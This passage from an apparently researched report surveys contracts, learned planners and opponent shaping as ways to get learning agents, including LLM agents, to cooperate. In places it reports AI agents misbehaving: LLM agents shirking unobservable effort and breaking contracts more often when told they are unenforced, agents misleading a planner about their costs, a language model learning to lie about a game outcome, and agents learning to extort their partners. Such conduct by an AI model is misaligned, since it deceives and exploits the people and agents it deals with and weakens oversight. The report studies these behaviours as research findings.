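| Contract enforced by code | 38.9% | 87.3% | 99.9% |

Even with enforced contracts, selfish agents found the best outcome in only 38.9% of games, compared with 99.9% for prosocial agents. When Huang and colleagues removed the effort choice, the difference shrank to 16 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant. This supports their explanation that selfish agents shirk when the contract can't control their effort.

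However, the measure makes the loss look larger than it is. One hard worker and one slacker would count as a complete failure, although they achieve 97% of the best welfare in the example above. In the experiment, selfish agents with enforced contracts earned 63% of what prosocial agents earned without contracts. Part of this shortfall was unrelated to effort, because the selfish agents cooperated only 82% of the time.

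The middle column also weakens the case that contracts work only with especially prosocial agents. Models without instructions about whose payoff to maximise reached the best outcome in 9% of games without a contract and in 87% with an enforced one. Unenforced agreements worked just as well for them. The prompt may have contributed to this, since an example prompt from Huang and colleagues told the agents to honour their commitment.

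### Contracts in the fishing simulation

Huang and colleagues also added contracts to GovSim, the simulated fishery of Piatti and colleagues. Each month the fishers could propose rules and adopt one with three votes out of five. In one condition nothing enforced the rules, and in another a program applied them to everyone's catch. The number of prosocial fishers ranged from none to five.

Groups of five prosocial fishers caught about 120 tons more than groups of five selfish ones, and their lakes lasted about four months longer. The most a group can catch sustainably is 600 tons. Unenforced agreements raised the catch by about 30 tons. Enforced contracts did not raise it, and they lowered it by 28 tons when regrowth was predictable.

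The enforced contracts failed because they set catch limits too low. One group of GPT-4o agents agreed to limit themselves to 1.5 tons each per month until the lake recovered to 75 tons. With 50 tons in the lake, they could have taken 2.5 tons each and still had 75 the next month. Groups renegotiated inefficient contracts in only 12% of the rounds in which they could have. When all the fishers were selfish and regrowth was predictable, the lake lasted 8.3 months with enforcement, compared with 6.2 without it, but the fishers used the extra time poorly.

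Incomplete contracts don't explain these failures. When regrowth is predictable, a nearly ideal contract only has to limit each fisher to 10 tons a month from a full lake. Prosocial instructions also raised the catch by about as much when regrowth was predictable as when it varied. If the instructions helped mainly by filling gaps in contracts, they should have helped much less when regrowth was predictable. The fishing results therefore show that the instructions worked, but they are poor evidence for the theorem.

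An agent's belief about enforcement can also matter. In a small test with Grok 4.1 Fast, Huang and colleagues changed only whether the prompt described the contract as enforced. In one-round games, the violation rate was 4% when it did and 27% when it didn't. In the fishery, where the limit was a strict 3 tons each, the rates were 51% and 85%.

### What prosocial instructions can add

The prosocial agents differed from the selfish ones only in their prompts. A prosocial fisher was told that if it caught 10 fish and the others caught 40, its reward would be 50. This instruction states the team reward, so the near-perfect scores mostly show that the models follow it. A designer who can give every agent this instruction may not need contracts. In the prisoner's dilemma with hidden effort, prosocial agents did equally well without contracts.

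Contracts are most useful when different people control the agents, but in that case an instruction to act prosocially is hard to rely on. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a single selfish agent can earn more than the others while causing a prosocial group to collapse. A developer therefore has a reason to leave the instruction out. Huang and colleagues suggest that agents could inspect each other's code before cooperating, but they did not test this.

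Most models don't seem to be prosocial by default either. Huang and colleagues estimated a prosocial weight at or near zero for four of the five models, based on how they played without contracts or special instructions. The fifth, GPT-4o, had an estimated weight of at least about 4. Cooperation in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma requires a weight of 1/2. In the hidden-effort example, high effort by both agents becomes an equilibrium only at a weight of 2, because slacking gains an agent 0.33 and lowers welfare by just 0.17. A mildly prosocial agent could therefore cooperate visibly and still slack.

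Occasional inspections may be easier to arrange. If someone checked effort in one game out of ten, a penalty of 3.4 for slacking would cost a slacking agent 0.34 on average, slightly more than the 0.33 it gains. The inspections would have to be reliable, and the agents would have to be able to pay the penalty.

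## Using a planner that learns the incentives

A planner is an agent outside the game that sets the other agents' incentives to raise the social objective. It can learn both which behaviour to pay for and how much to pay, and unlike a marginal-cost toll, it doesn't need a formula for the harm each agent causes. In the contract experiments, the researchers already knew which behaviour to pay for, so the agents only had to find a price.

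A planner can't learn this by simply following the gradient of welfare. Suppose it pays *b* to each agent that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma. Welfare leaves out the planner's payments, so it is still 2 + 2*x* + 2*y*, where *x* and *y* are the agents' probabilities of cooperating. This formula doesn't contain *b*, so its gradient with respect to *b* is zero. The payment raises welfare only later, by changing what the agents learn.

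### Looking one learning step ahead

In 2018, Baumann and colleagues solved this problem by having the planner maximise the welfare that will follow the agents' next learning step. For the prisoner's dilemma with a learning rate of η, the calculation is as follows.

1. The payment changes each agent's gradient from −1 to *b* − 1.
2. One learning step therefore changes both *x* and *y* by η(*b* − 1).
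3. Welfare after the step is 2 + 2*x* + 2*y* + 4η(*b* − 1).
4. This rises with *b* at a rate of 4η, so the planner increases *b*. Once *b* is above 1, the agents start to cooperate more.

For any game, let *W* be welfare, *p* the planner's setting, θᵢ the number that determines agent *i*'s policy, and *P*ᵢ the payment that the agent expects. If the learning steps are small, the planner's gradient is approximately

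Σᵢ ηᵢ × (∂²*P*ᵢ/∂*p*∂θᵢ) × (∂*W*/∂θᵢ)

The second factor is how much the planner's setting changes the agent's gradient, and the third is how much the agent's policy changes welfare. In the example, each agent contributes η × 1 × 2. Baumann and colleagues adapted the rule from a method that agents use to shape each other's learning for their own gain. They also subtracted a small cost for payments and capped each payment at 3, because nothing else in the example would stop *b* from rising.

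The planner was tested on pairs of simple gradient learners that started with a 25% chance of cooperating. The prisoner's dilemma had the same payoffs used in this report, while chicken and the stag hunt had slightly different ones. The table shows the probability of mutual cooperation, averaged over ten runs.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
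| With the planner, after 4,000 rounds | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| After 4,000 more rounds with the planner switched off | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |
| Planner with budget-neutral payments | 91.4% | 98.9% | 69.2% |
| Planner with estimated values | 61.3% | 52.2% | 96.0% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the planner first rewarded cooperation, which required little total reward because cooperation was rare. Once the agents mostly cooperated, it stopped the rewards and instead fined defection, which was now rarer. The amounts it gave and took fell towards zero.

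The switch-off test shows that the agents still needed the threat of a fine, except in the stag hunt, where they kept cooperating without the planner because mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. It isn't an equilibrium in the other two games. The figure for chicken varied widely between runs and may show a decline that was still under way. Welfare also had less room to fall in this version of chicken, because one agent giving way to the other is nearly as good for welfare as mutual cooperation.

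With budget-neutral payments, the planner could only move reward from one agent to the other. Baumann and colleagues suggest that this works well in chicken because neither agent wants mutual defection, so the planner only has to discourage one agent from exploiting the other. In the stag hunt, the planner would help most by making mutual cooperation more attractive and mutual defection less attractive, but a transfer can't reward or punish both agents at once.

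However, a large enough transfer from defectors to cooperators makes cooperation dominant in the stag hunt too, as the earlier contract did, so the planner failed to find a solution that existed. The average and spread of its results are consistent with about seven runs succeeding and three collapsing. The look-ahead rule may explain the failure. When both agents defect, if one switches to cooperation, welfare rises by 3.5 in this version of chicken and by 2 in the prisoner's dilemma, but does not change in this stag hunt. The planner's gradient therefore fades as the agents approach mutual defection in the stag hunt.

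The last row is closest to practice because the planner estimated the gradients from play instead of calculating them exactly. In the prisoner's dilemma, its average rewards and fines rose from 0.77 per round to 3.31, yet it achieved less cooperation. Cooperation fell least in the stag hunt, probably because roughly correct incentives are enough when the good outcome is already an equilibrium.

### Steering agents to a better equilibrium

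When a good equilibrium exists, a planner can pay agents to move to it and then reduce the payments. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) studies how little the planner can spend. The planner can pay agents but not fine them, and can assume only that they are no-regret learners.

A fixed total budget is not enough, however large. Suppose the two agents in the stag hunt from the first section both hunt hares, for a reward of 1 each, and the planner has 100 to spend. To make either agent want to switch alone, the planner must offer more than 1 for hunting the stag. The agents could accept every such offer and hunt hares in all other rounds. The budget would run out after fewer than 100 rounds with accepted offers, and the agents would then hunt hares forever. Their total regret would stay finite, so their average regret would go to zero,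 as the no-regret condition requires.

The average payment per round can still shrink to zero. The planner pays a small bonus α for hunting the stag, plus 1 if the partner hunts a hare.

| Agent's own reward, with payments | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 4 + α | 1 + α |
| Hunt hare | 3 | 1 |

1. Hunting a hare now costs an agent at least α, whatever its partner does.
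2. An agent with an average regret of ε can therefore hunt hares in at most a fraction ε/α of rounds.
3. The planner pays each agent at most α per round, plus 1 in the rounds when its partner hunts a hare, so the average payment is at most α + ε/α.
4. This is lowest when α = √ε. If ε is 0.0001, the best bonus is 0.01, agents hunt hares at most 1% of the time, and each receives at most 0.02 per round on average.

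As regret falls, the planner can use a smaller bonus, but for typical algorithms, reducing the guaranteed limit on payments tenfold takes 10,000 times as many rounds.

This method can't bring about cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. Even when both agents cooperate, each would need a payment of more than 1 in every round to keep cooperating, so the payments would never shrink. Baumann and colleagues' planner avoided this expense because it could fine defectors, and nobody pays a fine when everyone cooperates.

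The planner must know the game's payoffs and an upper limit on the agents' regret. In games with several steps, the payments it needs also depend on what it can observe. A fixed cap on the payment per round is enough if the planner sees each agent's whole policy, including what the agent would have done in situations that never arose. Zhang and colleagues prove that no single cap works for every game if the planner sees only what happened. The situation in which a payment would help may be so rare that the payment has to be enormous, while paying in common situations would also cost money at the good equilibrium. Steering is still possible if the cap can grow, but reducing the limit on average payments tenfold then takes 100 million times as many rounds.

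### Agents that reward each other or share losses

A central planner has to collect information about every agent, and the system depends on the planner working. Agents can instead learn to set incentives for each other. *D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2022) describes several such methods. In one of them, LIO, each agent has a second neural network that takes the others' actions as input and outputs how much reward to give them. An agent trains this network to increase its own reward from the environment, minus a penalty for giving. Unlike the one-round gifts described earlier, these rewards can benefit the giver because they change what the recipient learns. But each agent needs access to the others' policies and rewards, and Gemp and colleagues point out that nobody has explained where the extra reward comes from.

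In D3C, each agent keeps a share of its existing loss (a quantity to be minimised, the opposite of a reward) and assigns the rest to other agents. Every agent then tries to minimise the sum of the shares it holds. Each agent's shares add up to 1, so the group's total loss doesn't change. In the prisoner's dilemma, if each agent assigns a share *s* to its partner, cooperating changes its mixed reward by −(1 − *s*) + 3*s*, which is positive once *s* exceeds 1/4.

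To decide when to share more, agents estimate a local price of anarchy. The ordinary version depends on all possible policies, so it is usually impossible to calculate. The local version considers only the policies on the short line between the agents' current policies and those after the next learning step. For a small step Δ*t*, it is at most approximately the largest value, over all agents, of

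1 + Δ*t* × max(0, (*d* + *e*/μ)/*f*)

Here *f* is the agent's loss, which must be positive; *d* is the rate at which the loss rises as all agents learn; *e* is the rate at which it would fall if only this agent learned; and μ is a constant from the smoothness bound.

With μ = 1, *d* + *e* is the harm that the other agents' learning does to this agent. When the two gradient learners in the first section took their first step of 0.1, each agent's reward fell from 2 to 1.8, but an agent that moved alone would have received 2.1. So *d* = 2 and *e* = 1, and their sum is 3, the externality of defecting. If loss is 5 minus reward, *f* is 3 and the bound is 1 + 0.1 × 3/3 = 1.1.

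Under the resulting learning rule, each agent starts by keeping about 99% of its own loss. It then tries a random change to its shares for a while. If its results get worse, it moves its shares in the opposite direction, and otherwise it leaves them alone.

Gemp and colleagues tested D3C on a Braess network with four drivers, where opening a shortcut raises selfish learners' travel time from 65 to 80 minutes. Drivers using D3C came close to the best possible time. In Cleanup, D3C did better than training the agents separately. Under a team reward, two of the five agents always cleaned and earned nothing while the other three ate, whereas agents using D3C took turns and all earned something.

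Cooperation wasn't always stable. In the Coin Game, where agents are tempted to take each other's coins, pairs learned to cooperate, went back to selfish shares and defected for a time, and then cooperated again. D3C also relies on agents reporting their rewards honestly. Gemp and colleagues show that sharing is an equilibrium only under narrow conditions, so D3C suits agents from one developer better than a marketplace of unrelated agents.

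### Paying an agent whose preferences are unknown

In principal-agent reinforcement learning, a principal pays an agent to take actions that benefit the principal, and both learn as they go. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) proves that a two-phase method can lead to nearly optimal welfare even if the principal doesn't know the agent's rewards at first.

1. The principal finds the smallest payment that makes the agent choose each action in each situation. It offers one amount for many episodes, sees how often the agent takes the action, and then raises or lowers the offer, halving the range of possible amounts each time.
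2. The principal treats these payments as the prices of the actions and learns which actions are worth buying.

The smallest payment that secures cooperation equals what the agent gives up by cooperating, so a principal that maximizes its own payoff also maximizes total welfare. Suppose cooperation costs the agent 1 and is worth 3 to the principal. The principal pays 1 and keeps 2, which is also the gain in welfare. If cooperation were worth only 0.5 to the principal, the principal would not pay for it, and welfare would be higher without it.

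Helou measures success by welfare regret, the total welfare lost compared with the best policy. According to the theorem, welfare regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average loss goes to zero. If the agent's regret and the regret of the principal's learning algorithm both grow with the square root of the number of episodes, the theorem's upper bound on the average loss can fall by almost 68% for every tenfold increase in episodes, ignoring constants and slowly growing factors. This requires the agent's regret to stay low whatever payments the principal offers, and every situation to occur often enough during the first phase.

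The theorem covers only one principal and one agent, so it doesn't show that a planner can manage several agents learning from each other. In Helou's simulation, a fixed subsidy for a less polluting action raised welfare, but the simulation didn't test the two-phase method.

### A planner for a resource shared by people

The most thorough test of a learned planner involved human players. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) uses a game in which four people share a pool that starts at its maximum of 200 units. Each round, a manager divides some or all of the pool among the players. They keep what they like as earnings and return the rest, which grows by 40% when it goes back into the pool. If the manager hands out all 200 units and the players return 143, the pool refills, so they can keep 57 between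 them every round. If they return nothing, they share 200 units once and the game ends. The players cannot talk to or punish each other.

To build the planner, Koster and colleagues first recorded several hundred games in which people played under simple rules, then trained neural networks to imitate those people. Finally, they trained the planner on these simulated players, using reinforcement learning to maximize the players' total earnings. The planner had a memory, so it could take the whole history of a game into account.

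They then recruited 640 new people and compared the planner with three fixed rules. The equal rule gives everyone the same amount, the proportional rule divides the pool in proportion to what each player returned in the last round, and the mixed rule is halfway between the other two.

| Manager | Games that lasted all 40 rounds | Games that lasted with all four players active |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rule | 5% | 5% |
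| Mixed rule | 30% | 30% |
| Proportional rule | 60% | 0% |
| Learned planner | 65% | About 36% |

The equal rule let players rely on the others' returns instead of making their own, and the pool soon ran out. Under the proportional rule, a player who returned nothing once got nothing in the next round, and so had nothing to return and could never rejoin. Often only one player was left to sustain the pool. Under the learned planner, total earnings were about 150% higher than under the proportional rule, the best of the three, and the Gini coefficient was just over 0.2 instead of just under 0.4.

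The planner divided resources more equally when the pool was full and favoured those who returned more when it was low. It also cut off players who returned nothing, but usually for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer.

Koster and colleagues turned these observations into a rule they could explain to players. With *R* units in the pool, the manager divides a fraction *w* = (*R*/200)²² equally and the rest in proportion to what each player last returned. Because the exponent is high, equal sharing starts only when the pool is almost full. A player who has just returned nothing gets 50 units from a full pool, about 15 when the pool is at 190, 4 at 180 and less than 0.1 at 150. Free riders therefore lose their income when the pool shrinks, but get another chance once the others have refilled it.

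In a second experiment, the rule and the planner both produced higher earnings than the proportional rule, with no clear difference between the two. The rule gave the most equal result. Koster and colleagues then trained a new planner on simulated players that had learned from the additional games. This planner produced somewhat higher earnings than the rule, but they were less equal. Players clearly preferred the rule, which they judged fairer and easier to understand. The instructions may explain part of this preference, since players were told how the rule worked but only what the planner's goal was.

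The effect lasted as players gained experience. When groups played three games in a row, earnings rose from the first game to the third under the new planner and fell under the proportional rule. However, all the players came from Britain and the United States. The planner also decided how much each person received, and it would have less control in an open fishery, where everyone can take what they want.

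### Many local pools

People and programs often share several resources with different neighbours instead of one common pool. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) simulates 50 individuals on a network, each at the centre of a pool shared with its neighbours. Individuals tend to copy neighbours who are doing better, and those with too few resources can't cooperate. A planner divides up every pool.

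The fixed rules failed much as they had with people. Equal division ended with almost no cooperation, while proportional division kept about half the population cooperating, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.65. On networks where a few individuals have many links, a learned planner reached nearly full cooperation, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3.

Training this planner was difficult because a few bad early decisions could cause a collapse from which it learned little. With reinforcement learning alone, none of the eight runs reached the target of 90% cooperation, and the average was 5%. When the planner at first imitated the equal and proportional rules, the average rose to 61%, but still no run reached the target. Seven of eight runs reached it when the planner could also imitate a version of the rule that Koster and colleagues had drawn from their planner.

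Oin and colleagues also derived a simpler rule from the result. It protects individuals with few links from poverty, rewards contributions from those with a moderate number, and redistributes resources from those with the most. The simple rule performed about as well as the planner and was more robust to changes in the network or the game's parameters. The simulated individuals imitate each other instead of learning from reward, so neither result shows how self-interested learning agents would respond.

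### Wrong models, manipulation and bad objectives

A planner chooses incentives by predicting how agents will respond, so a wrong prediction can do harm. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a planner together with a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen next. The model also infers agents' hidden traits, such as their skill at building houses, from their behaviour. The planner can then practise on episodes the model predicts, which reduces the number of trials on real agents. In tests on placing facilities, forming teams and setting taxes, the planner achieved better results than standard methods, and it needed fewer real trials in the tasks where this was measured.

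The tax test also included a planner with a less accurate world model that did not infer agents' traits. This planner raised equality but cut productivity so much that its overall score, the product of the two, was lower. The more accurate model assumes that each agent's traits are fixed, so its predictions would gradually become less reliable if an agent's skills or preferences changed.

Agents may also mislead the planner on purpose. In Helou's first phase, an agent that loses 1 by cooperating could refuse every offer below 2.5. If this phase lasts 1,000 rounds, the agent gives up at most 1.5 per round, then earns an extra 1.5 each later time the principal buys its cooperation. The principal still gains 0.5 from each purchase, so welfare recovers. But if the agent demands more than 3, the principal stops buying and both lose.

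Such an agent would have high regret, because it would have earned more by accepting the same offers, so the theorem excludes it. But the agent knows that accepting would have changed the later offers. Helou cites research showing that, without any assumptions about how agents respond, the principal's average loss can't be guaranteed to shrink. Simulated players with fixed behaviour can't reveal this problem, because they never learn to exploit the planner trained with them.

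Even an accurate planner that nobody manipulates can pursue the wrong objective. Suppose welfare included the planner's payments but not their cost. In the prisoner's dilemma, the planner could then give 3 to each of two defectors, and welfare would be 8, more than the 6 they would get by cooperating without payments. The planner's gradient would no longer be zero, but it would point towards paying all agents regardless of what they do.

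Using a convenient substitute for the intended objective can cause less obvious mistakes. The network planner's reward was the average stock of resources, which usually grows when individuals cooperate but doesn't measure cooperation or fairness. Total earnings can also be too narrow an objective. In the human experiment, the retrained planner produced higher total earnings than the simple rule, as it was trained to do, but the players preferred the rule.

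## Training agents among others that learn

Charges, contracts and planners change what agents earn. A designer can instead leave the rewards and rules alone and change only the training, so that each agent learns how its behaviour affects what its partners learn. Researchers call such an agent "learning-aware". They use the term "opponent shaping" for steering another agent's learning, even when both sides gain. A "naive learner", the independent learner described earlier, ignores how its partners learn.

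In the prisoner's dilemma, shaping requires repeated play, because defection always gives a higher payoff than cooperation in a single round. Over many rounds, an agent can make cooperation more rewarding for its partner by responding to the partner's earlier moves.

### The term that ordinary learning leaves out

Suppose an agent defects after its partner defects, and cooperates with probability *p* after its partner cooperates. The partner cooperates with probability *y* in every round, whatever happened before. In the long run, the agent cooperates in a fraction *py* of rounds. Its average reward is 1 − *py* + 3*y*, and its partner's is 1 − *y* + 3*py*.

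1. A naive agent's gradient for *p* is −*y*, so it learns to stop reciprocating.
2. The partner's gradient for *y* is 3*p* − 1, so the partner learns to cooperate more if *p* is above 1/3.
3. If the partner's learning rate is η, its next step changes *y* by η(3*p* − 1). Raising *p* slightly therefore raises the partner's next *y* by 3η times as much.
4. Each unit of *y* is worth 3 − *p* to the agent. Including this effect changes the agent's gradient to −*y* + 3η(3 − *p*).

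If *p* and *y* are both 0.5 and η is 0.1, the gradient is −0.5 + 0.75 = 0.25, so the agent learns to reciprocate more.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced this extra term in a method known as LOLA. For any two agents with expected rewards *V*₁ and *V*₂, the first agent follows

∇₁*V*₁ + η(∇₂*V*₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂*V*₂

The first part is the ordinary gradient. The second multiplies the agent's effect on its partner's gradient by the partner's effect on the agent's reward. The planner's look-ahead rule in the previous section adapts it.

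In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each agent −1 per round and mutual defection −2, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 and pairs of LOLA agents −1.06. The LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, the LOLA agent earned −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54. Both did better than agents in a naive pair, but the LOLA agent gained more.

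A LOLA agent needs its partner's reward function and policy parameters, and it assumes that the partner is a naive learner. In the Coin Game, about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour, but this fell to about 60% when they had to estimate each other's policies from behaviour. If both agents use LOLA, each wrongly treats the other as a naive learner. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt itself. The calculation is also impractical for language models because, as Piche and colleagues note, its complexity grows with the square of the number of parameters.

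### Extortion

An agent that shapes its partner for its own benefit has no reason to share the gain equally. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson described extortion strategies for repeated games. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) defines an agent's surplus as what it earns above the payoff for mutual defection. An extorter guarantees that its surplus is a fixed multiple of its partner's, whatever the partner does.

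For a multiple of 3 in the prisoner's dilemma used here, the extorter can cooperate with probability 0.6 after its partner cooperates and always defect after its partner defects.

| How often the partner cooperates | Extorter's reward | Partner's reward | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Half the time | 2.2 | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| Always | 3.4 | 1.8 | 5.2 |

The extorter's partner does best by always cooperating, so a naive learner moves towards full cooperation even though the extorter defects in 40% of rounds. Welfare more than doubles, but the extorter gets three quarters of the gain.

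Extortion can also work on people. In the laboratory experiments of *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played against computer programs, and more than half of the extortionate programs ended with a higher average score than mutual cooperation would have given them.

### How extortion can turn into cooperation

When two extorters with fixed strategies play each other, each cooperates only after the other has, and then only 60% of the time, so cooperation dies out and both get a payoff of only 1. But if they keep learning, they can escape this outcome. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) explain how in three steps in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*.

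1. **A naive learner invites extortion.** A learning-aware agent that trains against naive learners learns to extort them, even if it starts by always defecting.
2. **Two extorters push each other towards cooperation.** With the strategy above, cooperating once more costs an agent 1, but raises the chance that its partner cooperates next by 0.6, which is worth 1.8. Both agents therefore gain by cooperating more. Suppose they end up always cooperating after cooperation and 40% of the time after defection. They then settle at full cooperation and get 3 each, while an agent that switched to constant defection would get only 2.2.
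3. **A mixed population supplies both pressures.** Playing naive learners pulls an agent away from defection and towards extortion. Playing other learning-aware agents pulls it from extortion towards cooperation.

Meulemans and colleagues tested the account in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with 32 random seeds. Mixed populations learned to cooperate, but groups of only learning-aware agents kept defecting against each other. These agents change their policies too slowly to see each other learn, so they get no evidence that their behaviour affects what a partner does later.

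The account also explains why LOLA agents cooperate when they look a few of their partner's learning steps ahead but do badly when they look many steps ahead. Each agent imagines its partner as a naive learner, when the partner is actually another LOLA agent. The imagined learner still resembles the real partner over a few steps, so both pressures are present. When the agents look many steps ahead, it no longer does, and each tries to extort the other.

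Unlike LOLA, Meulemans and colleagues' method doesn't need the partner's parameters. The agent's policy takes in a history of several episodes, which shows how the partner's behaviour changes. In a two-player version of Cleanup, agents trained this way got naive partners to do more of the cleaning. When two of these agents played each other, they shared the cleaning more evenly and attacked each other less than agents trained with older methods did.

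### Varied partners instead of naive learners

Sequence models, the family of networks that includes language models, can adapt during a game without changing their parameters. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) asked in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* whether this adaptation could replace the naive learners. If an agent adapts quickly within each game, its partner can extort it during that game, while ordinary training slowly changes both agents from game to game.

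The agents were small sequence models trained on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating on the first move and after each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents were not told which kind of partner they had. Each agent maximised only its own reward, using either a standard policy-gradient method or an algorithm that simulated the next 15 rounds with the agent's own predictions and favoured actions that led to better results.

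With both algorithms, the agents learned to cooperate with each other across 10 random seeds. Cooperation collapsed into mutual defection when Weis and colleagues either removed the fixed strategies or revealed at the start of each game whether the partner was a learner and, if not, its exact strategy. An agent given this information doesn't need to work out its partner's strategy during the game, so it never develops the adaptability that others could exploit. For the simulating algorithm, removing the fixed strategies also changed the data used before training, so the standard algorithm better isolates their effect.

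Weis and colleagues also tested the steps separately:

- Agents that trained only against fixed strategies learned to find the best response to each within a single game.
- When a new agent trained against a frozen copy of one of these, it learned to extort it. With the standard algorithm, the extorter earned about 1.25 per round, compared with 1 for mutual cooperation.
- When two such extorters trained against each other, they moved towards cooperation. With the standard algorithm, some pairs later fell back to defection.

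The last result means that the pressure towards cooperation doesn't guarantee that agents will keep cooperating. The networks were also tiny by current standards, with 128 units of memory, and played only this game.

### Language models as shapers

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tested shaping with two copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B. The games included the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, with the payoffs used in this report, and matching pennies, in which one player wins what the other loses. The pair played five episodes of 20 rounds at a time. The naive copy updated its parameters after each episode. The shaper saw a running count of past outcomes and updated only after all five episodes, to increase its total reward.

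| Game | Two naive learners, average each | Shaper | Naive partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the stag hunt, shaping solved the problem for both agents because the shaper's best outcome was also its partner's. In chicken, it left welfare unchanged and only decided who gave way. In the prisoner's dilemma, it raised welfare from 2 to 4.06, but the partner's reward fell from 1 to 0.10. A designer who cares about the worse-off agent would therefore prefer mutual defection.

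This is harsher than extortion in the strict sense, which never leaves the partner with less than 1. The naive model could have earned at least 1 by defecting. It may have kept cooperating because it had learned to cooperate almost always and so rarely tried anything else. The shaper first cooperated less, then held its rate of cooperation steady while its partner kept cooperating, and finally almost stopped cooperating.

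To get mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, Garcia Segura and colleagues had to raise the shaper's payoff for it from 3 to 6, so they changed the reward as well as the training. Giving the shaper the sum of both payoffs didn't work, because the shaper then cooperated while its partner defected.

Piche and colleagues had more success at making language models reciprocate, with a method called Advantage Alignment. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent's average. Ordinary training reinforces actions with a high advantage for the agent itself. Advantage Alignment adds the partner's advantage, multiplied by a weight with the same sign as the agent's own recent advantages. The agent therefore learns to help its partner when its own results have recently been better than average, and to hurt the partner when they have been worse.

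If both agents in the prisoner's dilemma cooperate half the time, cooperating has an advantage of −0.5 for the agent and +1.5 for its partner. When the agent gives its partner's advantage a weight of 0.5, the total is −0.5 + 0.75 = 0.25, so training reinforces cooperation. With a weight of −0.5, the total is −0.5 − 0.75 = −1.25, so training discourages it.

Besides the repeated prisoner's dilemma described earlier, Piche and colleagues tested a bargaining game in which two models exchange messages about how much they value some coins and then propose how to split them. The table shows average rewards per round for versions of Qwen 2.5 7B.

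| What training increased | With its own kind | Against a selfishly trained agent | What the selfish agent got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of both rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Own reward, with Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The team reward worked best when both agents were trained with it, but it left an agent defenceless against a selfish one. Advantage Alignment achieved a smaller gain but protected the agent. A new model trained against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate. One trained against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to low reasoning effort, learned to cheat, for example by claiming that scissors beat rock in the rock-paper-scissors hand that decided who valued the coins more.

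The method isn't reliable yet. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy behaviour, and all three attempts with another model, Olmo 3 7B, broke down. Training also requires the other agent's advantages, so the designer needs access to both agents' rewards, although the finished agent doesn't need that access.

### Who gains, and who controls the training

A learning-aware agent can cooperate with a copy of itself but mostly defect against a naive learner. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a rule for updating a policy from the agent's own experience. The rule faced a copy of itself in 40% of training, a naive learner in another 40%, and an agent that nearly always cooperated or nearly always defected in the remaining 20%. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two copies of the trained agent cooperated in 99.8%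 of their final rounds. When the trained agent played a naive learner, the naive learner ended up cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and the trained agent in only 16.4%.

The cooperation between copies is weak evidence that selfish training can produce cooperation, because Lee and colleagues trained both copies on the average of their two rewards. But their tournament supports the three-step account, because two older shaping methods trained only against naive learners had the lowest scores when they played copies of themselves in chicken.

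How fast agents learn also affects who gains. When Hilbe and colleagues simulated two separate populations that evolved at different rates, the slower one learned to extort the faster one and in one case took over 90% of the surplus. A developer that rarely updates its agent might gain in the same way from developers that update theirs often.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from two-player games with few actions. In the Coin Game, Lee and colleagues' method learned no shaping and behaved like an ordinary learner. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026), whose method tries to influence what other agents believe, found benefits in controlled games but less reliable results in richer games with hidden roles. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) reports that Advantage Alignment can handle more than two agents and continuous actions.

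The approach therefore suits a designer who trains all the agents and can choose their partners. In an open marketplace, the designer can train only their own agents to reciprocate, while other developers may train theirs to extort. Freezing an agent's parameters before release is only a partial defence. The frozen agents of Weis and colleagues still adapted within each game, which was enough for a new agent to extort them.

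## Repetition, reputation, recommendations and mediators

A designer may be unable to change the agents' training or move money between them, but can often change the setting in which they meet. The designer might decide whether the same agents meet again, what they can see of each other's past, whether they receive advice, and whether they can delegate their choice of action. These decisions don't change the payoffs of the game itself.

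### Repetition

Suppose that after each round of the prisoner's dilemma, the same two agents play another round with probability δ. Both follow the grim trigger rule, cooperating until one of them defects and then defecting forever.

1. An agent that defects gets 4 instead of 3 in that round, a gain of 1.
2. In every later round it gets 1 instead of 3, a loss of 2.
3. The expected number of later rounds is δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ).
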